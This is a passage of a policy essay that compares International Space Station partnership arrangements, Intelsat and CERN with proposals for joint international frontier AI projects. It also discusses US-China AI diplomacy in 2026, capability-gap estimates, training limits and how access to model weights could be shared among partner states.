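The rocket supply came under threat next, when Ukraine fired cruise missiles at the Progress Rocket and Space Center in Samara on the night of 14–15 August 2026. The center builds the Soyuz-2 rockets used for more than 90 percent of Russian launches. Early reports said the missiles had hit a clean room for the rocket's electronics, but Hendrickx (2026), in *An analysis of Ukraine’s missile strike on the Progress rocket factory*, found that these reports had misidentified what was hit. Satellite images showed two impact areas, and the building that analysts had taken for the final assembly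 hall was undamaged. He concludes that the damage may have been significant but that the attack probably achieved only part of its aim.

Ukraine's military later said that it had hit a workshop where engines for Soyuz-type rockets are assembled and a neighboring aircraft plant, according to UNN's *A fire covering approximately 5,000 square meters has been reported* (2026). Ukraine, as a country at war, has an interest in making its strikes sound effective, and Russian officials admitted only localized damage. The Progress launch that November does not show how serious the damage was, because the factory could have finished that rocket before the attack. Lost production would show up later, when Roscosmos ran short of rockets built before the attack.

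### China and Tiangong

China already has an independent space station, Tiangong, while Russia is still planning one. Crews have lived on Tiangong since 2021, and its three main modules have been in place since late 2022. It is much smaller than the International Space Station and normally houses three people, but China builds and launches everything needed to keep it running. The number of workers does not explain the difference from Russia, since China's main space company employs more than 180,000 people, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, only slightly more than the whole Russian industry.

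China was never a partner in the International Space Station, and no Chinese astronaut has visited it. In 2007 a Chinese vice minister of science, Li Xueyong, said China would like to take part. In 2010 the head of ESA, Jean-Jacques Dordain, said he was ready to propose inviting China, but the partners had to decide together and the United States was opposed. American officials worried that China would use what it learned for its military, much as some had worried about Russia before 1993.

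In April 2011, Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, which bars NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies, or on hosting official Chinese visitors at its sites, unless Congress specifically allows it. Congress has renewed the amendment in later spending laws, with an exception for activities that NASA certifies as safe after consulting the FBI.

China's plans for a space station predate the Wolf Amendment, which is evidence against the simple claim, often made, that this exclusion caused Tiangong. China's leaders approved a crewed space program in September 1992, almost 19 years before the amendment and before the United States had invited Russia into the partnership. The program had three stages: a spacecraft for astronauts, then a small orbiting laboratory, then a permanent station. China approved detailed plans for the large station in September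 2010, also before the law. It launched its first small laboratory, Tiangong-1, in September 2011, only five months after the law passed, so most of the work on it must already have been done.

Exclusion could still have made China's own station more likely to survive. The plans China approved in 1992 might have shrunk or stalled, as Freedom did, and a Chinese government with a laboratory on the International Space Station might have been less willing to pay for a second one in orbit. Europe and Japan, which joined in 1988, have never launched astronauts on their own vehicles, but they could not do so before joining either, and Europe chose to contribute laboratories and cargo ships. China had put its first astronaut into orbit in 2003, four years before Li's remark, so it was asking to join with a working spacecraft and a station already planned.

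The schedule shows no sudden increase in Chinese effort after the refusals. Such an increase would have been better evidence that exclusion mattered. In 2010 China aimed to complete its station around 2020, and it finished about two years late, partly because its heavy rocket failed in 2017. Internal papers might show that ministers used the American ban to defend the budget, which would support the smaller claim that exclusion helped protect a project China already wanted.

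The ban also could not keep Soyuz technology from China, because Russia had already sold it. Under a deal in 1994 and 1995, after Russia had joined the American-led partnership and while NASA was paying for the flights to Mir, Russia provided China with training, spacesuits, a capsule, and life support and docking systems. Chinese engineers drew on these to design their own spacecraft, Shenzhou, which allowed China to fly without the partnership.

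## Proposals for opening a leading AI project to other states

The United States brought Russia into the space station and kept China out. Writers who want several states to develop advanced AI together disagree about whether to include China.

Most of their proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forethought's 2025 study of Intelsat defines AGI as AI that can match the best people in virtually all economically important mental work. Forethought's 2026 plan uses a stricter definition, requiring AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. An AI that matched the best people in every field but was more expensive than human workers would meet only the 2025 definition.

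### Reasons for sharing, and objections

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, argue that a race between the two countries could cause a war before either had won, because the one falling behind would have reason to attack while it still could. They don't think disarmament would work, because a country that gives up advanced AI loses its medical and economic benefits, whereas one that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on something more useful. Sharing AI is easier, since anyone who has a model can copy it at almost no cost, but each government might suspect the other of sharing an inferior model and keeping a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose that the two governments jointly run the best AI laboratory in the world.

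This does not fully solve the problem, since each government would still need to be sure that the other had no better laboratory of its own. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes a partial solution in which rivals raise their investments in a joint project in matching steps. The more a country puts in, the less likely it is to be hiding a second project of the same size.

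Forethought worries more that one government might control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It argues that in a coalition of democracies, each member would fear losing power to the others and would insist on checks.

Another argument for a joint project is that it could pool safety work. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, points out that the best security engineer and the best safety engineer each help only one developer, which may not have the most capable system. A single project could use both, and if it were far enough ahead, it could slow down to fix a problem without being overtaken. But states could also pool safety research without building the most capable systems together. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) assigns these tasks to separate institutions, an AI Safety Project for safety research and a Frontier AI Collaborative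 to develop and distribute the technology.

The objections are serious, and Forethought lists several of them itself. Involving more governments would slow decisions, which could let a competitor catch up, and would give more people the chance to leak or steal the technology. Brundage suggests limiting leaks by dividing technical secrets among the staff, but acknowledges that dividing them too much could make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. A monopoly would also concentrate power and might reduce innovation, and this objection is hard to address because a joint project ends the race only if it has a monopoly or a very large lead. Forethought tentatively prefers an international project to the alternatives, but in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) it describes its papers on the subject as work in progress that it does not plan to continue.

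*A CERN for AI is a distraction* rejects the approach. It urges governments to agree first on red lines that no AI developer may cross, then on an inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy. It argues that red lines already have wide support, citing AI companies' promise in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments to define which risks they would consider intolerable.

### An American majority, modeled on Intelsat

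Intelsat set up the first global network of communications satellites. Under its interim agreements of 1964, votes depended on expected use, which gave the United States 60.1 percent. The United States could therefore block any decision, but the fourteen most important kinds of decision needed another 12.5 percent of the votes. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not stop them. New agreements in 1973 capped the American share at 40 percent.

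Forethought's plan would give the United States primary control in a similar way. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries that matter to chip production: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. The plan would reserve 10 percent for all countries that comply with its limits on training. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent, but companies would have no vote.

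The United States could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI, when to deploy it, and whether to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore have to win over at least five of the other eight founders. The draft treaty in the plan's appendix requires only the two-thirds vote. This would weaken the other founders, because the United States could get the remaining 15 percent of the votes it needs from countries that bought shares later.

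Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> calculations unless the project approved the training run and could verify that the model could not automate much of AI research. Countries outside the project that kept to the same limit would get cheap access to its AI, a share of the profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut off AI-related trade with countries that exceeded the limit.

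A majority of votes would not stop the United States from seizing the whole project once it had built AGI, so Forethought adds physical safeguards. Half of the computing power would be in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding state would have access to switches that shut down the data centers, which would let an ally stop the project but not run it. If engineers can make it work, each founder would also hold an encrypted part of the weights, and nobody could use the weights unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

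Forethought gives several reasons why Washington might accept such limits. Other countries would share the cost and contribute talent, and the United States would secure its supply of chips. Those countries could also threaten to withhold chips or chipmaking machines, or to start their own AGI project. The United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, because no other company can currently replace Taiwan's TSMC, which makes advanced chips, or the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that produce them. Forethought nevertheless leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. China could not be a founder, because Forethought assumes the United States would refuse, but it could buy shares later.

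### Shareholding, CERN and other designs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would leave AGI to private companies and let people and governments everywhere invest in them. In his open global investment model, even rival states could buy shares, perhaps up to 20 percent each. A company's home government would regulate it but promise not to nationalize it. Bostrom thinks this is more practical than creating a new international body, because property law and stock markets already exist. Share ownership is very unequal, but he calculates that it is still spread somewhat more evenly across the world than control of a US government project would be, even if every American had an equal say.

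But owning shares would not guarantee access to the technology. If the United States banned exports of its best AI, a Chinese investor could still receive dividends, but China would not get the AI. Bostrom expects rivals to keep their own projects for now, though the chance to invest might make those projects less urgent.

Other writers take CERN as their model because its member states jointly build and manage scientific instruments that most of them could not afford alone. Brundage imagines a small coalition of companies and countries that grows over time. It would first develop chips and data centers secure enough to prevent theft, then work on safety and agree on a plan for developing more capable AI. It would build AI well beyond human ability only after those steps, and would distribute scaled-down versions around the world. Brundage acknowledges that the idea still lacks a detailed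 plan that would satisfy companies and governments.

CFG's *Building CERN for AI* proposes a European version with a more modest membership. It takes up European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen's call for such an institution, and proposes a budget of €35 billion over three years and a focus on making AI trustworthy. The plan would create a new laboratory in Europe rather than open an existing leader's project to other states.

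Several proposals would form a smaller club or a stricter monopoly:

- *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the United States and its allies could train frontier models in a public-private partnership. A separate agreement would deny advanced chips to countries without certified AI regulation.
- *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) wants mid-sized economies, which it calls "bridge powers", to build frontier AI together. It estimates that the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent.
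- *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a consortium of states with a monopoly on developing the most advanced AI.

Goldstein and Salib's proposal for a joint laboratory goes furthest in admitting a rival. A leading American developer would merge with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI with DeepSeek, and both governments would put their AI investments into the new laboratory. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt a version to each country's politics and values. The two countries would also split the computing power for running AI roughly equally, because a copy of the model would be of little use to a country that could run it only on a small scale.

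| Proposal | Who would start it | China's place |
|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and Salib's laboratory | The United States and China | Equal partner from the start |
| Bostrom's investment model | Companies with shareholders worldwide | Could buy shares from the start |
| Forethought's Intelsat plan | The United States and eight allies | Could join later, but not as a founder |
| Brundage's CERN for AI | A small group of companies and countries | Not settled in his outline |
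| Partnership in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | The United States and its allies | Outside |
| *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* | Mid-sized economies | Outside |

### What AI writers take from the space station

Writers on AI mention the station but have made little argument for it as a model. The fullest treatment seems to be a few lines in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which mentions the station alongside CERN and ITER, an international fusion reactor project whose members include the United States, China and Russia. The paper uses the station as an example of rivals working together and of countries sharing costs too large for some of them to bear alone. A footnote supports the point about rivals by mentioning that NASA works with Roscosmos. The passage does not discuss how the two agencies divided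 control, or what NASA did when Russian hardware was late.

Brundage names the station once, in a list of other possible analogies that includes Intelsat. *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* mentions it together with CERN and dam projects, but presents the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as a better analogy. Forethought's plan has an American lead and Goldstein and Salib's article proposes a rival as a partner, as in the station program, but neither mentions the station.

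Unlike these writers, Stephen Roach gives a reason for the station's survival: mutual dependence. A reader commenting on his newsletter doubted that the analogy extends to today's technology rivalry with China. The reader wrote that the station was a bounded project with high sunk costs, whereas dependence on Chinese technology is often treated as a security risk in American politics.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

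By late November 2026 the United States and China were discussing AI safety, but not joint development. In July, MacCarthy wrote in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026) that Washington was using export controls to decide who could use American models, while China was moving toward keeping its best models closed and limiting them to approved users. In September David Sacks, a top AI adviser to President Donald Trump, said of any promise China might make about AI, "We don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026).

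Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month. Their governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost the same, except that the American text uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses "AI". The White House said the leaders had agreed on Trump's term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

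Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the US-China talks to cover technological cooperation. One of them, Paul Triolo, said each country would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other.

On 29 September Trump and six American technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on how the companies regulate themselves, through internal controls and outside audits. It had no foreign signatories.

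The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. That week the US Commerce Department had tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centers in other countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that on the day of the meeting Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

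The next day Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but he did not say what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). China's record of the meeting adds little, according to jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

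Trump also said he would not allow American companies to build data centers abroad. Such a ban would conflict with Forethought's plan, which relies on data centers in allied countries to protect those countries from an American takeover. He wanted to sell China only older chips, which is far from the equal division of computing power that Goldstein and Salib propose.

China has made the broader diplomatic offer. In July 2025 it proposed a global AI cooperation organization, possibly based in Shanghai, to promote shared benefits and narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, according to Xinhua's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025). The proposal did not offer other states a share in the control of a leading Chinese developer.

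No government appears to have publicly offered other states a share in a frontier AI project. Von der Leyen's call for a European CERN for AI comes closest, but Europe has no leading public project to open. Neither does the United States, where private companies build the leading systems. Before the US government could offer other countries a partnership like the one it offered Russia in 1993, it would have to buy a stake in these companies, hire them or compel them to take part.

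## Where the station arrangement fits a frontier AI project and where it does not

The station's rules would suit an AI project among allies better than one between the United States and China. With modest changes, the United States could copy NASA's managing role, the trial period and payment in kind. The partners' incentive to stay is harder to copy, because it came from hardware that neither the United States nor Russia could easily use alone.

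### What could carry over

NASA could make decisions for the whole station but could not command Russian hardware. Forethought proposes a similar division in its plan for a US-led coalition, requiring allied consent only on the largest questions. But most allies would have less leverage than Russia did. Russia could refuse because it owned and ran Zvezda, whereas the United States already controls about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power. The partners would need to control something physical, such as the data centers that Forethought would place on their territory.

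Staged entry would be fairly easy to arrange, because some governments already cooperate in ways that could serve as a first stage. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly examined Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). States could move from shared tests to shared incident reports, then to supervised use of each other's best models, and only then to joint training. The Mir flights suggest two ways to improve such a trial. Someone should be responsible for deciding whether it has failed, as nobody was in 1997. It should also test the conduct that the project will later need. On Mir, NASA saw Russia mainly as a paid supplier and learned little about whether Russia would finance its own modules for the later station. Similarly, a partner that behaves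 well with a restricted model may behave differently once it can copy an unrestricted one.

Allies could earn rights by contributing in kind, with chips, electricity, staff or lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto chips. Like NASA and ESA, they would have trouble agreeing on what each contribution was worth, and some would be worth less than they seem. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* argues that this matters little while China lacks the advanced chips and memory to use it. The same argument would apply to an ally that offered a power station when chips were scarce.

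Many of the researchers foreign governments could offer may also be in the United States already. Qian cites research showing that people of Chinese origin made up 35.7 percent of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. But Forethought suggests that foreign researchers could become reluctant to help build AI that one country would control, and that their governments might forbid them to. Giving those governments a place in the project could keep the researchers available.

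Sharing only what passes through an interface is riskier with AI than it was on the station. The nearest equivalent in AI is an API, which lets a partner send questions to a model and get answers without receiving the weights. An engineer cannot work out how to build a solar cell from the current it supplies, but a developer can train a cheaper model on a better one's answers, a technique called distillation. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Anthropic, an American developer, has accused Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, and other Chinese companies of doing this with millions of exchanges. These are allegations from a competitor. A joint project could at least limit how many questions each partner asks and suspend any partner that cheats.

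Limited access also weakens safety checks, as it did on Mir. Because of the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the two institutes ran only a selection of their cyber tests and based their overall score for the model on one set of 41 tasks. They tested the American models with safeguards switched off, to measure their maximum capabilities. A joint project could let inspectors from partner states test the full model thoroughly inside the data center that holds it, without taking a copy home.

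Mutual dependence is the hardest feature to reproduce. The station needed regular propellant and constant electricity, so each side could hurt the other but would soon have suffered in return. A chip works for years after delivery, so its supplier has power over a project's growth but much less over the computers already running. If only one side depends on the other, that side will look for a way out. The United States funded Dragon to end its reliance on Soyuz, and Axios reports that Chinese companies have used smuggling networks to get restricted Nvidia chips. A project could make its members depend on one another continuously by splitting control over the weights or by locating essential services in different countries, but every such link would also be a way to stop the project.

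### Copies, rival programs and hidden training

If Russia had left the station and managed to detach Zvezda, it would have had one aging module and would have had to pay to keep it in orbit. A partner that left an AI project with a complete copy of the weights would have the project's main product, and the other partners might not know it had the copy. The *Agreement concerning cooperation on the Civil International Space Station* requires partners to go on protecting data after they leave. This is a reasonable safeguard for drawings but a weak one for weights, because a state willing to leave over AI would have a strong motive to break the promise.

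A copy of a model loses value as the technology advances. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. If the project kept up the recent American pace, a partner that left with the project's best model and never improved it would, after seven months, be about as far behind as Chinese models have been on average. The partner would also need enough chips to run the model at scale. But it could train the model further, and seven months might be long enough for whatever it wanted to do.

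It would be safer if no partner ever held a complete copy, as in Forethought's plan to split the encrypted weights among the nine founders. If any six of the nine parts were enough to use the model, up to three founders could leave with their parts without disabling the project, and they could not run the model themselves.

The station agreement also left its members free to compete. Under Article 2, it does not affect what a partner does in space outside the station program, so Russia could fly Mir until 2001 and is now planning another station of its own. A rival station might take money from the shared one but did not threaten it, whereas a rival AI project would continue the race that a joint project was meant to end. This is why Forethought would have members stop training frontier models elsewhere.

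Intelsat is a better precedent here, though not an encouraging one. Its ban on separate regional systems held for roughly as long as the other members lacked the technology to do without the Americans. The interim agreements of 1964 ruled out such systems, according to Forethought, but the agreements of 1973 included a procedure for setting them up. Domestic competitors appeared in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s. The Soviet Union launched a rival system in 1971, but it stayed small.

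A ban on AI training would be harder to enforce. Governments can detect a rocket launch, and anyone with a telescope can watch a space station, but a training run takes place inside buildings that look like other data centers, and a developer may rent chips in a third country. The largest runs are easier to find because they need so many chips and so much electricity. Forethought's limit of 10<sup>27</sup> calculations depends on this, but Chinese developers have built strong models with far fewer. Epoch AI estimates 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and, more speculatively, 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, both from late 2025. The limit is about 240 times the first figure and 67 times the second, so a country could obey it and still build models that were only months behind. A lower limit would catch more of them, but inspectors would have to watch many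 more data centers.

### A strategic technology in private hands

The station was a civil laboratory. The Pentagon had no formal need for it in 1993, and owning a share gave no country a decisive military or economic advantage. Frontier AI could give one, and the same model can serve an army and a business. Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models had done so in six or seven. The simulated network had no defenders, so the results don't show that these models could break into a well-protected company. Kyle Chan testified to a US House committee that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both defense and attack.

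Forethought replies that strategic value can be a reason to share. It says the US government chose a multinational satellite system because satellites mattered strategically and because it wanted influence in developing countries. But that system was mainly commercial, and armed forces set up their own systems. Letting each partner judge which uses are peaceful, as on the station, would also be difficult in an AI project. The station's laboratories were separate rooms, but a single model cannot be divided that way, so the project would have to control each use, perhaps by running the model only in data centers that record every request. It could instead exclude all military work, but each government might then want a second project for its armed forces, and the race would continue in those projects.

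Private companies helped build the station too, but mostly to order. Space agencies were the only buyers for modules, so whoever controlled the agencies' budgets controlled the work. AI companies have their own customers and investors, so a government could sign a treaty and find that its best developer would not cooperate. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China.

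A contract might solve this. COMSAT, a private company that the US government had set up, managed Intelsat for its first 15 years and hired other companies to build the technology. Forethought proposes that an AI project similarly hire one or more existing AI developers and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise carry out. That could tempt a company short of chips, though its shareholders might still object to giving up its own frontier models.

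### Russia in 1993 and China in 2026

Russia joined the station when it was short of money and no longer an enemy. It also had a working station of its own, which the United States lacked. Chinese AI developers are poorer than their American rivals but not desperate. Investors in Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, were willing to wait for profits. The company listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion. By July it was worth about $65 billion, according to CAISI (2026), although its revenue the year before had been only $105 million.

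China is also close behind in capability. CAISI, the US government's testing center, estimated the gap twice in 2026, in its evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and GLM-5.2 (CAISI, 2026). UK AISI measured only cyber skills, using an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a figure for the gap across dozens of tests.

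| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models with the American frontier since 2023, on a combined index of benchmarks | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, in cyber, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with the American models it matched | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
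| UK AISI | An open-weight model with the frontier, on cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours | The best Chinese models with earlier American ones | 6.5 months |

News reports often give the gap as a percentage difference in scores instead. Stanford's figure was 2.7 percent. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports an estimate from Bloomberg Intelligence, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gives about 3 percent. These figures do not contradict the ones in the table, because a small difference in scores can represent many months of work if progress on the test is slow.

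The estimated gap also depends on the choice of tests. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, but eight months behind on CAISI's, some of which are unpublished. In July, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Axios announced that China had erased the American lead. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI reported that K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. They tested only cyber skills, so K3 may have been closer in other fields. CAISI's May comparison covers publicly released models, but a joint project would also have to worry about unreleased ones.

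The gap between American and Chinese models could grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts it at up to nine months, as China's developers face export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Anthropic believes stricter American policy could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, though the company would also gain from restrictions on its Chinese competitors.

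A country seven months behind can still hope to win, so it has less reason than Russia had to accept an American managing role. The leader has reason to fear that it would lose its lead by sharing. Negotiators of a joint project would need to know how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could comfortably slow down, but when Qian asked people in Washington, nobody had a clear answer.

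The organizers of a frontier AI project would also have to decide whom to invite. In 1993, one Russian agency and a few companies could supply most of what NASA wanted. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers. Goldstein and Salib's merger of one American and one Chinese laboratory would exclude nearly all of them.

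Washington could offer chips to China as it once offered money to Russia. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. But NASA's money mostly kept Russian factories making familiar spacecraft, while more chips would directly speed up a rival's AI. Washington would mainly want restraint in return, which its 1993 bargain over Russian missile exports did not reliably secure.

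A smaller bargain may be more realistic. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers are less interested in reaching AGI than in using AI throughout the economy. If he is right, China might accept reliable access to good models instead of a share in building the most powerful one. Export controls would obstruct this bargain too, but neither country would have to give up its own laboratories.

### Fifty months of negotiation

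The partners signed the new agreement about 50 months after they invited Russia, and it entered into force about 88 months after the invitation.

AI has recently changed much faster than that. Researchers often track it by the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time in tests by METR, a research group. The table also shows UK AISI's slower estimate from November 2025, eight months for its own cyber tasks.

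| Interval after the invitation | Months | Doublings at 4.2 months | Doublings at 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's $400 million contract with Russia | 6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Signature of the new agreement | 50 | 12 | 6 |
| Launch of the first module | 60 | 14 | 7 |
| Entry into force | 88 | 21 | 11 |

This comparison illustrates scale and is not a forecast. Twelve doublings would turn a one-hour task into one of about 4,100 hours, or two years of full-time work. Twenty-one would turn it into about a thousand years, which nobody could test. At eight months per doubling, the one-hour task would grow to only about two weeks of work by signature. The doubling time also keeps changing. By February 2026, UK AISI had shortened its estimate for cyber tasks to 4.7 months, also at 80 percent reliability, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Two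 later models then exceeded both trends.

Cooperation began sooner than the treaty dates suggest. NASA was paying Russia under the new contract within months of the invitation, and crews lived on the station before the agreement entered into force. Intelsat's founders signed interim agreements about two years after the US law that led to the negotiations, and COMSAT had already ordered the first satellite by then. An AI project could likewise begin with a short interim agreement.

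The station agreement contains some shortcuts that would be useful in an AI treaty. Article 26 let it take effect between the United States and Russia once both had ratified it, without waiting for Japan. Article 27 lets the governments change the annex, which lists each partner's hardware, by written agreement and without another ratification. An AI treaty could put its limits on chips and training runs in a similar annex. But it would need more frequent reviews, because Article 24 has the station partners meet every three years, which is eight or nine doublings at the faster rate.

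An interim agreement could be a bad deal for the weaker members. Intelsat's early members accepted American dominance partly because they were promised new terms, which did reduce the American share. Forethought's draft would let the interim arrangement last until five years after the project builds AGI or until 2045, whichever comes first. By then the United States might have little reason to give anything up, so allies would be wise to insist on their most important protections in the interim agreement.

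### A part that only one partner can make

Suppose the United States leads a project with eight allies, one of which makes a machine that every advanced chip factory needs, as the Netherlands does through ASML. The project orders 20 machines at $400 million each for a factory due to open in two years, and plans to use the new chips in a training run a year later. The numbers in this example are invented.

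The machines arrive 12 months late, compared with 19 months for Zvezda. The project continues because existing data centers keep running, but the factory and the training run are both delayed. A year is longer than the average American lead over China since 2023. If the members have banned frontier training outside the project, none of them can make up the time alone.

To limit delay, the project could finance the machines directly and inspect the work, as NASA did with Zarya. It could also order spares. Forethought suggests that governments could promise to buy large numbers of chips in advance, which would make it less risky for suppliers to expand. The same promise could cover the machines. The project should also start on a substitute before it needs one. NASA waited until Zvezda was late, and its backups could do only part of Zvezda's job.

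Next, suppose the supplier raises its price. A fourfold increase, like that of Soyuz seats between 2006 and 2018, would take the bill from $8 billion to $32 billion. If a substitute would take six years to develop, the project would probably pay the extra $24 billion as long as avoiding that wait was worth more to it, almost regardless of the supplier's costs.

Article 12 of the station agreement requires partners that sell launch services to treat all the other partners alike in comparable circumstances. A similar rule would stop the supplier from favoring one ally, but it could still charge them all the same high price. A long-term price formula would protect the project better, if the members agreed on it before they gave up their alternatives. NASA, by contrast, was still negotiating for Soyuz seats years after the United States had decided to retire the shuttle. The members could also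 pay the supplier partly with a share of the project's profits, so that it would lose something by overcharging. A second supplier would be the strongest protection, but developing one would be slow and expensive. NASA spent about a decade on commercial crew and funded two companies to get one reliable vehicle.

Finally, the supplier could threaten to leave. Russia made this threat but did not carry it out, partly because it had no other customer for two Soyuz crews a year. A maker of unique machines would have other buyers, and Forethought lists selling to China among the threats allies might use. The shutdown switches in Forethought's plan could give the supplier another threat. If any founder could use them alone, the supplier could stop the whole project at once. Requiring three founders to act together would reduce that risk but would also make it harder for the allies to stop an American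 takeover.

The members could require the supplier to fill existing orders and service its machines for several years after it leaves. They could also copy Canada's duty to hand over drawings, tools and spare parts, although these might be of little use without the supplier's engineers. A government determined to leave might ignore both duties. It would hesitate more if leaving also meant losing something it could not replace, such as American components for its machines or the use of AI that ran only in other members' data centers. Losing the use of that AI would not deter a supplier that already had a complete copy of the weights.
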